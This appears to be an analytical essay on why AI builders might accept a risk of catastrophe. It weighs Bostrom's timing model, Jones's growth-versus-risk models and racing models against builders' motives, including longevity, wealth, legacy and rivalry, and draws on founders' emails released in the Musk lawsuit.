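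Safety tests could help decide how long the pause should be. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so the tests can identify very dangerous systems but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, in one scenario they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The tests have no benefit if developers would launch regardless of the results.

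### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

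The paper takes a person-affecting view throughout, so the loss of future generations counts for nothing in its calculations. Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. He also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. He also predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

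### A death rate that rises with age

The basic timing model seriously overstates the death rate. It assumes that people have a 2.5% chance of dying every year, whatever their age. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. By Bostrom's own count of daily deaths, the actual number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population.

A constant 2.5% yearly risk of death gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. About 22% of people would die within a decade. An American man of 40 also has a little under 40 years left on average, yet his chance of dying within the next ten years is only about 4%. Most of his risk comes much later, and a launch in the next decade or so would come in time to save him from it. A yearly risk of 2.5% is typical of an American man in his late sixties. One critic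 complained that the paper took the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family, which is roughly right about the death rate.

The rule for when to stop waiting still works if the death rate changes. Writing *m*(*t*) for a person's death risk after *t* years, waiting pays as long as

*pr* > *m*(*t*)(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

What matters is the chance of dying in the coming year, not the number of years a person has left on average.

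The next table applies this rule to American men, again with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In US life tables, a man's chance of dying within a year is about 0.3% at age 40, 0.6% at 50, 1.3% at 60 and 4% at 75. The results come from replacing the constant rate in Bostrom's model with these rounded rates, and do not appear in his paper.

| Age | Expected years if launched today | Expected years if launched in a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
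|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,120 | 1,146 | About 12 years | About 6% |
| 60 | 1,120 | 1,134 | About 4 years | About 13% |
| 75 | 1,120 | 1,103 | None | 20% |

A 40-year-old who waits 12 years has about a 95% chance of surviving until the launch, which then has about a 94% chance of success. So his chance of reaching the long life he wants is about 89%, compared with 80% if the launch happens today. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the same wait would reduce his chance to about 70%.

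Even if death rates were twice as high at every age, the 40-year-old man should still wait about eight years. The choice is closer for the 75-year-old man, who would do best to wait between one and two years if his risk of death were half the usual for his age. Women have lower death rates, so they should wait somewhat longer than men of the same age, though for an average American woman of 75 the difference is only a few weeks.

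The correction also lengthens the best wait for the population as a whole, from eight months to roughly a decade. This estimate uses the actual world death rate and allows for some increase as people now alive grow older.

Someone's willingness to accept a very high risk to avoid dying of old age is therefore a poor guide to how soon they should want to launch. If the only alternative were never to launch, the 40-year-old would accept a risk of up to about 97% and the 75-year-old up to about 99%. Although these limits are almost the same, the 40-year-old should wait 12 years and the 75-year-old should not wait at all.

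Bostrom recognises part of this. He says that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. He also finds that a sudden fall in death rates, for instance from a medical breakthrough that does not depend on AGI, can lengthen the best pause. But a healthy 40-year-old already has a low death rate for the next ten years without such a breakthrough.

His more elaborate models change less when death rates fall, partly because they combine a 3% time preference with a life twice as good after success. Adding both assumptions to the basic model shortens the 40-year-old's best wait from 12 years to about four. If life after success would be ten times as good, the 40-year-old should launch immediately. He would be hurrying because he is impatient for a better life, since he is unlikely to die in the meantime. Without any time preference, the same tenfold improvement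 would shorten his wait by only a few months.

The pace of safety research matters at least as much. At a risk of 20%, the 40-year-old should launch immediately only if waiting would lower the risk by less than about 0.8% a year, for example from 20% to 19.9%. The 75-year-old should launch immediately unless waiting would lower it by more than about 14% a year. Someone in their forties who thinks safety research is making almost no progress could favour speed for selfish reasons. So could someone who thinks the risk is already very low, since at about 2% the 40-year-old should launch immediately even if waiting would lower the risk by 10% a year. The invented builders A and C, who both estimate the risk at 2%, would have no selfish reason to wait.

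All these calculations assume that one person controls the launch date. A company that stops while its rivals continue may not make the eventual launch any safer. Its leader could still have a selfish reason to support an enforceable agreement that everyone will wait.

Other ways of surviving death would lengthen the wait further. Several readers asked why the paper omits preserving the brain until later technology can revive the person. Bostrom replied that present methods have at least a somewhat decent chance of already being good enough, although hardly anyone uses them. If someone thinks preservation has a 50% chance of working, provided that superintelligence eventually goes well, they lose only half as much by dying before the launch. Even with Bostrom's constant 2.5% death rate, their best wait then rises from eight months to about seven years.

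### Binder's model and selfish actors

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, whose threshold, *λ*/(*λ* + *δ*), weighs the yearly risk from other causes of extinction, *λ*, against the yearly fall in deployment risk, *δ*. The aim is for humanity to survive until it has a safe superintelligence. Binder assumes that the eventual benefits are large enough to outweigh everything that happens before then, so none of it counts for or against waiting.

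Bostrom's threshold is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which becomes the same formula if people stop dying altogether after a successful launch. The models differ mainly in whose survival they measure.

That difference is why selfish actors accept a higher deployment risk, about 9% instead of 1% in the earlier example. Binder extends the point to governments and to actors who care most about the survival of their ideals or descendants. A government that feared destruction in a nuclear war might put *λ* close to 1% even in fairly peaceful times, which gives the 9% limit. Serious illness could have an even larger effect on a builder. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 20% chance of dying each year should selfishly want to launch at any risk below about 65%, compared with about 2% for a healthy man of 40.

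Better safety techniques could therefore sometimes make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the government will deploy AGI once the risk of catastrophe falls to 9%, and the current risk is 12%. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the government deploys immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait.

But without the technique, the government would have waited until ordinary progress brought the risk down to 9%, and then deployed a slightly more dangerous system. The technique does harm only if something would have prevented that later launch or made it much safer. For example, a treaty might have come into force in the meantime, or, if the actor were a dying chief executive, a healthier successor might have taken over.

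## How much risk greater wealth would justify

AGI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. Jones models a whole society, but his formulas also give a rough answer for one rich person, for whom greater wealth justifies very little risk.

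### The value of a year of life

Jones starts from the value economists place on an American life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. It is worth more than a year's consumption because people spend their first few thousand dollars on food and shelter, which they value far more than what they pay for them.

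How fast extra consumption loses value depends on risk aversion, *γ*. Jones scores a year of life as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1 − *γ*),

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's US average and death scores 0. He chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption for the average American. When *γ* is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the score, without limit.

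When *γ* is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. The average American scores 6. Doubling their consumption raises the score to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Someone who gambles their life for unlimited wealth therefore stands to lose 6 and can gain only 1. Economists call a score with a ceiling like this bounded utility, and any *γ* above 1 produces one. (Bostrom's *γ* of 0.26 measures how fast extra years of life lose value, so it isn't comparable.)

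### Choosing how long to run AI

In Jones's simplest model, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Running it for one more year therefore gives up 1% of the value of a year of life in exchange for 10% of consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

With *γ* at 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before further risk stops being worth taking. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With *γ* at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. With *γ* at 3, the total risk is 2%.

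If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on, even if *γ* is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Someone with a *γ* of 1 could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or no chance, depending on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, a difference nobody can measure.

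### Limits for a single decision

Jones's second model avoids that problem by calculating the highest one-off risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. He also considers cases in which AI halves the yearly death risk, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

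| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death risk halved | Singularity | Singularity, death risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2, infinite consumption would justify a risk of up to 14.3% if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, which halves the maximum justified risk to 7.1%. Even growth of 10% a year would justify a risk of up to 4.9%, because most of the benefit comes from the early increases in consumption.

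If *γ* is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that many economics studies use values above 1.

### Why longer life raises the limit

Jones says that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone who wants to be alive in 50 years has as much reason to avoid a 1% chance of dying of cancer as a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and only their total risk of death matters. The limit on how much a person can benefit from greater wealth also doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a person can enjoy each of them at their current standard of living.

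In the Effective Altruism Forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) explains why the risk limits are close to 25% when mortality is halved. With a 1% yearly death risk and a 1% discount rate, a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death risk makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of losing those 67 years reduces their expected value to 50, so the person breaks even. Greater wealth raises the 25% limit by only a few percentage points when *γ* is 2 or 3.

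If AI brings only wealth, caring more about the distant future lowers the limit on acceptable risk, because the years lost to extinction count for more. With *γ* at 2, Jones's limit for a singularity drops from 7.1% to 3.1% when he greatly reduces discounting. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because most of the gain in life expectancy lies far in the future.

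The 91.2% figure does not apply to a selfish person. Jones's social planner subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate because births add people whose welfare counts, and in this example the result is negative. A selfish person would not make this subtraction. One who values future years as much as present ones would accept a risk of about 50% to double their life expectancy, which is also Jones's result for a society with a fixed number of births.

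### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

Jones's simplest model assumes that growth stops when society switches off the AI. Houlden instead assumes that consumption keeps growing by 2% a year after that. With *γ* just above 1, a yearly extinction risk of 1% and AI-driven growth of 10%, this change reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk society should accept from about 31% to 14%. Under Houlden's assumption, society should not run the AI at all if the discount rate is low enough.

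Houlden also lets society pause before using AI to make it safer. In these examples, AI raises growth to 30% a year and starts with a yearly extinction risk of 1%. A six-month pause that lowered this risk by 5% or 10% often made people worse off because it delayed the benefits. He originally found that longer pauses were worthwhile only if extra consumption lost value fairly slowly as people grew richer, or if society discounted the future very little.

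In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind the results for longer pauses. The code had found the best choice among similar ones but missed better choices further away. With his corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some additional cases. For example, if *γ* is 2, the discount rate is 2% and each year of waiting lowers the yearly risk by about 10%, solving Houlden's model directly gives a best pause of about 14 years. The original post is therefore poor support for the claim that people who get little from extra wealth have no reason to wait.

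### One very rich person

Jones says that rich people should be less willing to take these gambles, but he does not calculate how much less. His formula for a singularity without any change in mortality gives an estimate:

limit = 1/[1 + (*γ* − 1)*v*] × 1/[1 + (*γ* − 1)*g*/(*r* + *m*)].

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* is ordinary growth (2%), *r* is the net discount rate (1%) and *m* is the yearly death risk (1%). Jones built the formula for a social planner, so applying it to one person is only an arithmetic exercise, which treats *r* as that person's own impatience.

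With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes 100 times the US average, or about $4 million a year, already has a score of 6.99 out of a possible 7. A year of life is worth 699 years of their consumption, so *v* rises from 6 to 699 and the limit falls from 1 in 14 to 1 in 1,400. In the next table, the limits for the average American at *γ* = 1.01 and 2 are Jones's, and the other figures come from his formulas.

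| *γ* | Average American, singularity | 100 times as rich, singularity | 100 times as rich, singularity and death risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 89% | 92% |
| 1.2 | 38% | 15% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.07% | 25% |

To accept a 25% risk for unlimited wealth alone, the rich person would need a *γ* of about 1.14 or less. If AI raised growth to 10% a year without a singularity, even a *γ* of 1.01 would not be enough, since the highest acceptable risk would then be about 24%. Jones said in a 2024 SIEPR interview, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that with growth of 10% a year, "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates," but someone already that rich would benefit little.

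The prospect of greater wealth also gives this person almost no reason to hurry. With *γ* at 2, waiting a year for infinite consumption would be about as bad for them as losing half a day of life.

Greater wealth for themselves therefore can't explain why billionaires would accept a high risk of extinction, unless they are barely risk-averse. If they knowingly accept such a risk, it must be mostly for other reasons, such as longer life, legacy or concern for other people. A longer life justifies about as much risk for a rich person as for the average American. Halving their yearly risk of death would justify an extinction risk of about 25%, and reducing it to the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes would justify about 46%.

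Concern for others can also raise the limit, because most people are much poorer than AI founders. With *γ* at 2, a singularity would justify a risk of about 14% for people who consume half the US average. But the formula gives a negative value to the lives of people who consume less than about $5,700 a year, wrongly implying that they would be better off dead. This makes the model unreliable for judging how much risk AI's benefits to the world's poorest people would justify.

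The conclusion about billionaires assumes that the ceiling stays fixed. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth could a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI created products that raised the ceiling by 10%, the rich person's limit at *γ* = 2 would be about 9% instead of 0.07%. The benefit would then come from new products that no amount of money can buy today. A founder could enjoy them without getting richer relative to other people, and perhaps without owning the company that invented them.

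The formula also counts only what people consume. A founder may want a larger fortune to gain influence or outdo a rival, and these benefits need not level off as those from consumption do.

The same reasoning gives selfish people a strong motive to pay for safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that a person whose life is worth $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. It then simulates how much society should spend on reducing AI risk if it ignores future generations. The amount averages about 8% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is very low or money does too little to reduce it.

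### Are founders less risk-averse?

The remaining possibility is that AI founders have an unusually low *γ*. In the same 2025 slides, Jones follows the result that people with a *γ* of 1 would take a 33% risk with a note in brackets, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" He also said in the 2024 interview that the people designing AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, but he offers no measurements in either place.

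In one experiment on entrepreneurs in general, researchers offered 2,288 Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of €300, and actually paid a few participants chosen at random. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers did, but the two groups made similar choices, both somewhat bolder than the employees' choices. Entrepreneurs were less worried about losing money than either of the other groups.

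The entrepreneurs' choices imply a *γ* between 0 and about 0.2, and the employees' choices imply 0.2 to 0.4. In Jones's model, these values mean that both entrepreneurs and ordinary employees would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity, which is hard to believe. Choices about €300 are weak evidence of how people would value a hundredfold increase in their consumption. The experiment is better evidence of differences between the groups, and those were small. Most of the entrepreneurs ran small businesses, and 17% had no employees.

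*Risk preference and entrepreneurial investment at the top of the wealth distribution* (Fossen, König and Schröder, 2023) uses a German survey that includes some people with fortunes of tens or hundreds of millions of euros. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The ratings barely changed with wealth across most of the population, then rose among the richest tenth. Entrepreneurs in the richest tenth had 42% of their wealth in their own businesses, compared with 24% for other entrepreneurs.

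This fits Jones's suggestion better than the Dutch experiment does. However, a self-rating does not give a value of *γ*, and the pattern may arise partly because some people became rich by taking large risks with their savings.

Founding a company is also ambiguous evidence of how risk-averse someone is. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) found that founders who attracted venture capital earned an average of $4.4 million from their companies. But the payoffs were so uncertain that someone with a *γ* of 2 and less than $700,000 in assets would have been better off in a salaried job. Hall and Woodward conclude that start-ups attract people who are less risk-averse, already richer, keen to run their own company or optimistic about their product. Optimism could lead someone with an ordinary *γ* to start a company and to underestimate the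 danger of what they are building.

People's willingness to take financial risks is a poor guide to whether they would risk their lives. At *γ* = 2, halving consumption would lower the score of the person who consumes 100 times the US average by only 0.01, and infinite wealth would raise it by the same amount. That person could stake half their fortune on a new company and still refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of death in return for unlimited money. Altman put essentially all his liquid wealth into Retro and Helion, which shows that he was willing to take large financial risks, but not that he would risk his life to become richer.

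## Legacy, curiosity and being the one who builds it

More wealth gives a billionaire little reason to risk extinction, but a billionaire may still want a place in history. Someone may want to be remembered for building AGI, to build it before anyone else, to find out how intelligence works, or just to be alive when AGI arrives. These motives lead to different choices, although people often group them together as glory or legacy.

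| Motive | If everyone dies | If a rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Being remembered | Nobody is left to remember | The rival gets most of the credit, but an existing reputation survives |
| Being first | Nobody is left to recognise the victory | The chance is gone |
| Scientific curiosity | Satisfied briefly, if the discovery comes before the disaster | Mostly satisfied if the rival publishes, unless the person wanted to make the discovery |
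| Witnessing | Satisfied, if the person lives long enough to see AGI arrive | Fully satisfied |

### Being remembered

People who want to be remembered should be cautious about extinction, but how cautious depends on the reputation they already have. Suppose being forgotten scores 0 and being remembered as the person who built AGI scores 100. A famous founder who would score 80 without building AGI would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction, because extinction would reduce that 80 to 0. An unknown researcher who would otherwise score 5 would accept a risk of up to 95%.

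A catastrophe that leaves survivors could be worse for someone's reputation than extinction. If being remembered for causing such a catastrophe scores −100, the founder's limit falls to 10% and the researcher's to about 48%. If reputation were the only motive, Altman and Musk should be more careful than a newcomer.

An old builder who wants fame has less reason to hurry than one who hopes for a longer life, because fame can also come after death. Builders who want fame hurry mainly to beat rivals, since the second person to build AGI will probably get much less credit.

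### Being first

If someone cares only about being first and expects to lose the race by being careful, then holding back and extinction both score 0 for them, so their risk limit is 100%. No real person is quite like this, if only because people also want to stay alive, but the more weight someone gives to being first, the more risk they will accept when a rival is close.

Economists have studied a milder version of this. In *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, Arthur Robson (1992) supposed that people care about their rank in wealth as well as wealth itself. He showed that someone who would refuse a fair bet if they cared only about money may then accept it. If winning $10,000 would take a person past 30 neighbours and losing it would drop them behind only 10, a coin toss for that sum leaves their expected wealth unchanged but gains them 10 places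 on average. The effect disappears near the top, where few people are left to overtake.

AI founders already rank near the top in wealth, but in a race to build AGI, coming first matters most, and several companies are close to doing so. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce how much they will try to lift, and found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This fits the idea that a close race encourages gambling, but a failed lift hurts only the weightlifter's chance of a medal, while an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race.

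### Curiosity

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known account of curiosity overriding caution. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

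Curiosity motivated scientists at Los Alamos, but many also feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Fear of a German bomb therefore cannot have been their whole reason for staying. We can't conclude that curiosity kept them there, though, because the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue.

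Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made a similar admission. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation in which he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The article quotes Oppenheimer's line beside this reply, and Hinton's use of "sweet" suggests that he had it in mind.

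People rarely invent an unflattering motive for themselves, so Hinton's answer is good evidence that curiosity mattered to him, but weaker evidence that he would have risked extinction to satisfy it. In the same conversation he said he did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, when he would be over 120. In 2023, after coming to think that AI might surpass people much sooner, he left Google so he could speak freely about the danger.

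Curiosity also gives a scientist more reason to build AGI than to deploy it. A working system in a secure laboratory would answer many of the scientific questions, and why it behaves as it does is itself a scientific question. Building first and debating what to do afterwards, as Oppenheimer described, is dangerous mainly if building the system can itself cause the catastrophe, because the debate would then come too late.

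### Being alive to see it

At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI smarter than people would most likely be good for humanity. He then said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Fortune (2025) and Scientific American (2025) report the remark in almost identical words.

Wanting to witness AGI can raise the risk of catastrophe a person will accept, because they would see AGI arrive even if it then caused a catastrophe. Suppose someone scores catastrophe at 0, not going ahead at 100 and success at 105. They would accept a risk of up to about 5%. Now suppose seeing AGI arrive is worth another 20 points to them, whatever happens next. If they would otherwise die without seeing it, success and catastrophe each gain 20 points, and their limit rises to about 24%. But if someone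 else would build it within their lifetime, not going ahead also gains 20 points, and their limit stays at about 5%.

The motive therefore matters most to people who are old or who think AGI will be slow to arrive without them. Musk was 54 and had several strong competitors, so he could have expected to see AGI without running an AI company. His remark also sounds more like resignation to a risk than willingness to increase it.

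Hinton has joked about wanting the opposite. Galchen (2024) reports in *Are We Doomed?* that Hinton, at 76, told students at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly because he was going to die before the end.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. The case made public some of what OpenAI's founders had written privately. The best-known passages concern rivals, control and money.

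In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab with the mission of creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". To reduce conflicts of interest, he also suggested that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. This would have weakened the profit motive but not the desire to be first.

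Musk worried most about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if the company won, because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may have been motivated by rivalry, a sincere fear of what DeepMind would do, or both.

Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, came closer to expressing a wish for a place in history. In a July 2017 email released by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". But someone who cared only about making AGI safe could have written the same thing.

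The founders also disagreed about who should be in charge. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that Musk demanded full control and, when they discussed succession, talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this to defend itself in the lawsuit, so its account warrants caution. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. If Musk did want to pass control to his children, he would have had a reason to beat rivals but also a reason to avoid extinction.

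In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that if he and his colleagues succeeded, they would have shown Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". The longer extract that OpenAI published shows that he meant raising money, although the line on its own looks like a wish to beat Musk to AGI.

In another entry from 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Tom's Hardware, he had just asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, so he was thinking about money and control together. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI had grown to almost $30 billion.

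The court did not settle what these passages reveal about anyone's motives. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judge held before the trial that Brockman's notes could be read in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims for that reason. Both sides also chose extracts that helped their case. The passages are still useful evidence that the founders cared who built AGI first, but none of them is about being remembered or about how much risk the writer would accept to win.

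### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams care who wins. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20% risk of disaster.

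Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because either team's AI would work with probability *s*. But the team's AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

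*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose *μ* is 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Two teams with an enmity of 1 then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If their enmity is halved to 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because it has little other chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it has to lower its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to compete. Its safety level is then its lead divided by enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

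The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

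Ignorance is always safest in the model, but AI companies publish test results for their systems and know roughly where their rivals stand. More secrecy might not help. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can prevent teams from building trust, and lower enmity always reduces the risk.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

In this model somebody always builds AI, and every team knows it. Yet if enmity is 0, every team chooses complete safety. So believing that others will build AGI anyway is not enough to make a team cut corners when it expects its rivals to be as careful as it is.

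People who use this argument usually think their rivals would be less careful. Coxon described this belief at Anthropic, and Musk's emails express a similar fear of DeepMind. To include it, suppose a rival will otherwise build AGI with a risk of catastrophe *R*. Not going ahead is then worth (1 − *R*)(1 − *e*), and the decision rule gives

limit = *R* + *e*(1 − *R*).

| Rival's risk | Limit with no enmity | Limit with an enmity of 0.5 |
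|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 53% |
| 25% | 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Without enmity, a builder should go ahead only if their own project is safer than the rival's. With an enmity of 0.5, they would accept a risk of up to 50% even to beat a rival whose AI was certain to be safe.

How a builder responds to a careful rival close to success would therefore reveal a lot about the builder's motives. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A builder who only wanted to keep AGI out of careless hands would be glad to do this, while one who wanted to be first would be tempted to decide that no rival was careful enough. OpenAI has kept competing, but this is hard to interpret because its leaders may sincerely believe that no such project exists.

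The argument also treats the rest of the race as fixed, but a new competitor can make it worse. With *μ* and enmity both at 1, and no team knowing its own or any other team's capability, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. Altman responded to Google's lead in 2015 by starting a new laboratory. Amodei and several colleagues left it and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each founder could say AGI was coming anyway, but each new company also gave the others another rival.

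An enforceable agreement to slow down would remove much of the reason for racing to keep AGI out of careless hands, so people with only that motive should welcome one even if they lost their lead. Someone who wanted to be first might also support an agreement if it kept them in front. Amodei's call for a slower pace is therefore ambiguous because, as Karpf noted, Anthropic was ahead when he made it. If a leading company supported a slowdown that would end its lead, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders were not racing to be first.

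## Caring less about future generations, and deciding for people who have not agreed

A builder who does not want to be first may still accept a high risk of extinction because they give little weight to future generations. How much weight future generations deserve is mostly a question of values, so better evidence about AI would not settle it. Even a builder with a good answer to that question might have no right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

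### Four ways to give the future less weight

Caring only about yourself and caring only about people alive today both exclude future generations, but someone with the wider concern might give up years of their own life for strangers. One critic compared the approach in Bostrom's 2026 paper to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone standing in the way of a goal. The comparison fits extreme selfishness, but not concern for eight billion people.

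Many defenders of the person-affecting view, a moral theory, hold that creating a happy person does nobody a favour, since a person who never exists can't miss out on anything. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and nobody minded, then nothing bad would have happened, on a strict person-affecting view. But most people would mind a great deal, because they want children or want humanity to continue, and anyone who cares about them has to take those wishes into account.

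Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, no matter who receives it. At 3% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of a person today, and the builder's own life 500 years from now is discounted just as much. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, usually reject pure time preference as a moral principle because a death doesn't seem less bad when it happens later.

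The next table uses Bostrom's timing formulas to calculate the highest risk at which someone with each attitude should launch superintelligence today, if waiting would lower the risk by 10% a year and life after success would be twice as good as life now. These figures do not appear in his paper. The last row assumes a constant population and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

| Whose lives count | No time preference | Time preference of 3% a year |
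|---|---|---|
| Only a man of 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Only a man of 75 | 28% | 31% |
| Everyone now alive | 6% | 16% |
| Everyone who will ever live | 1% | 12% |

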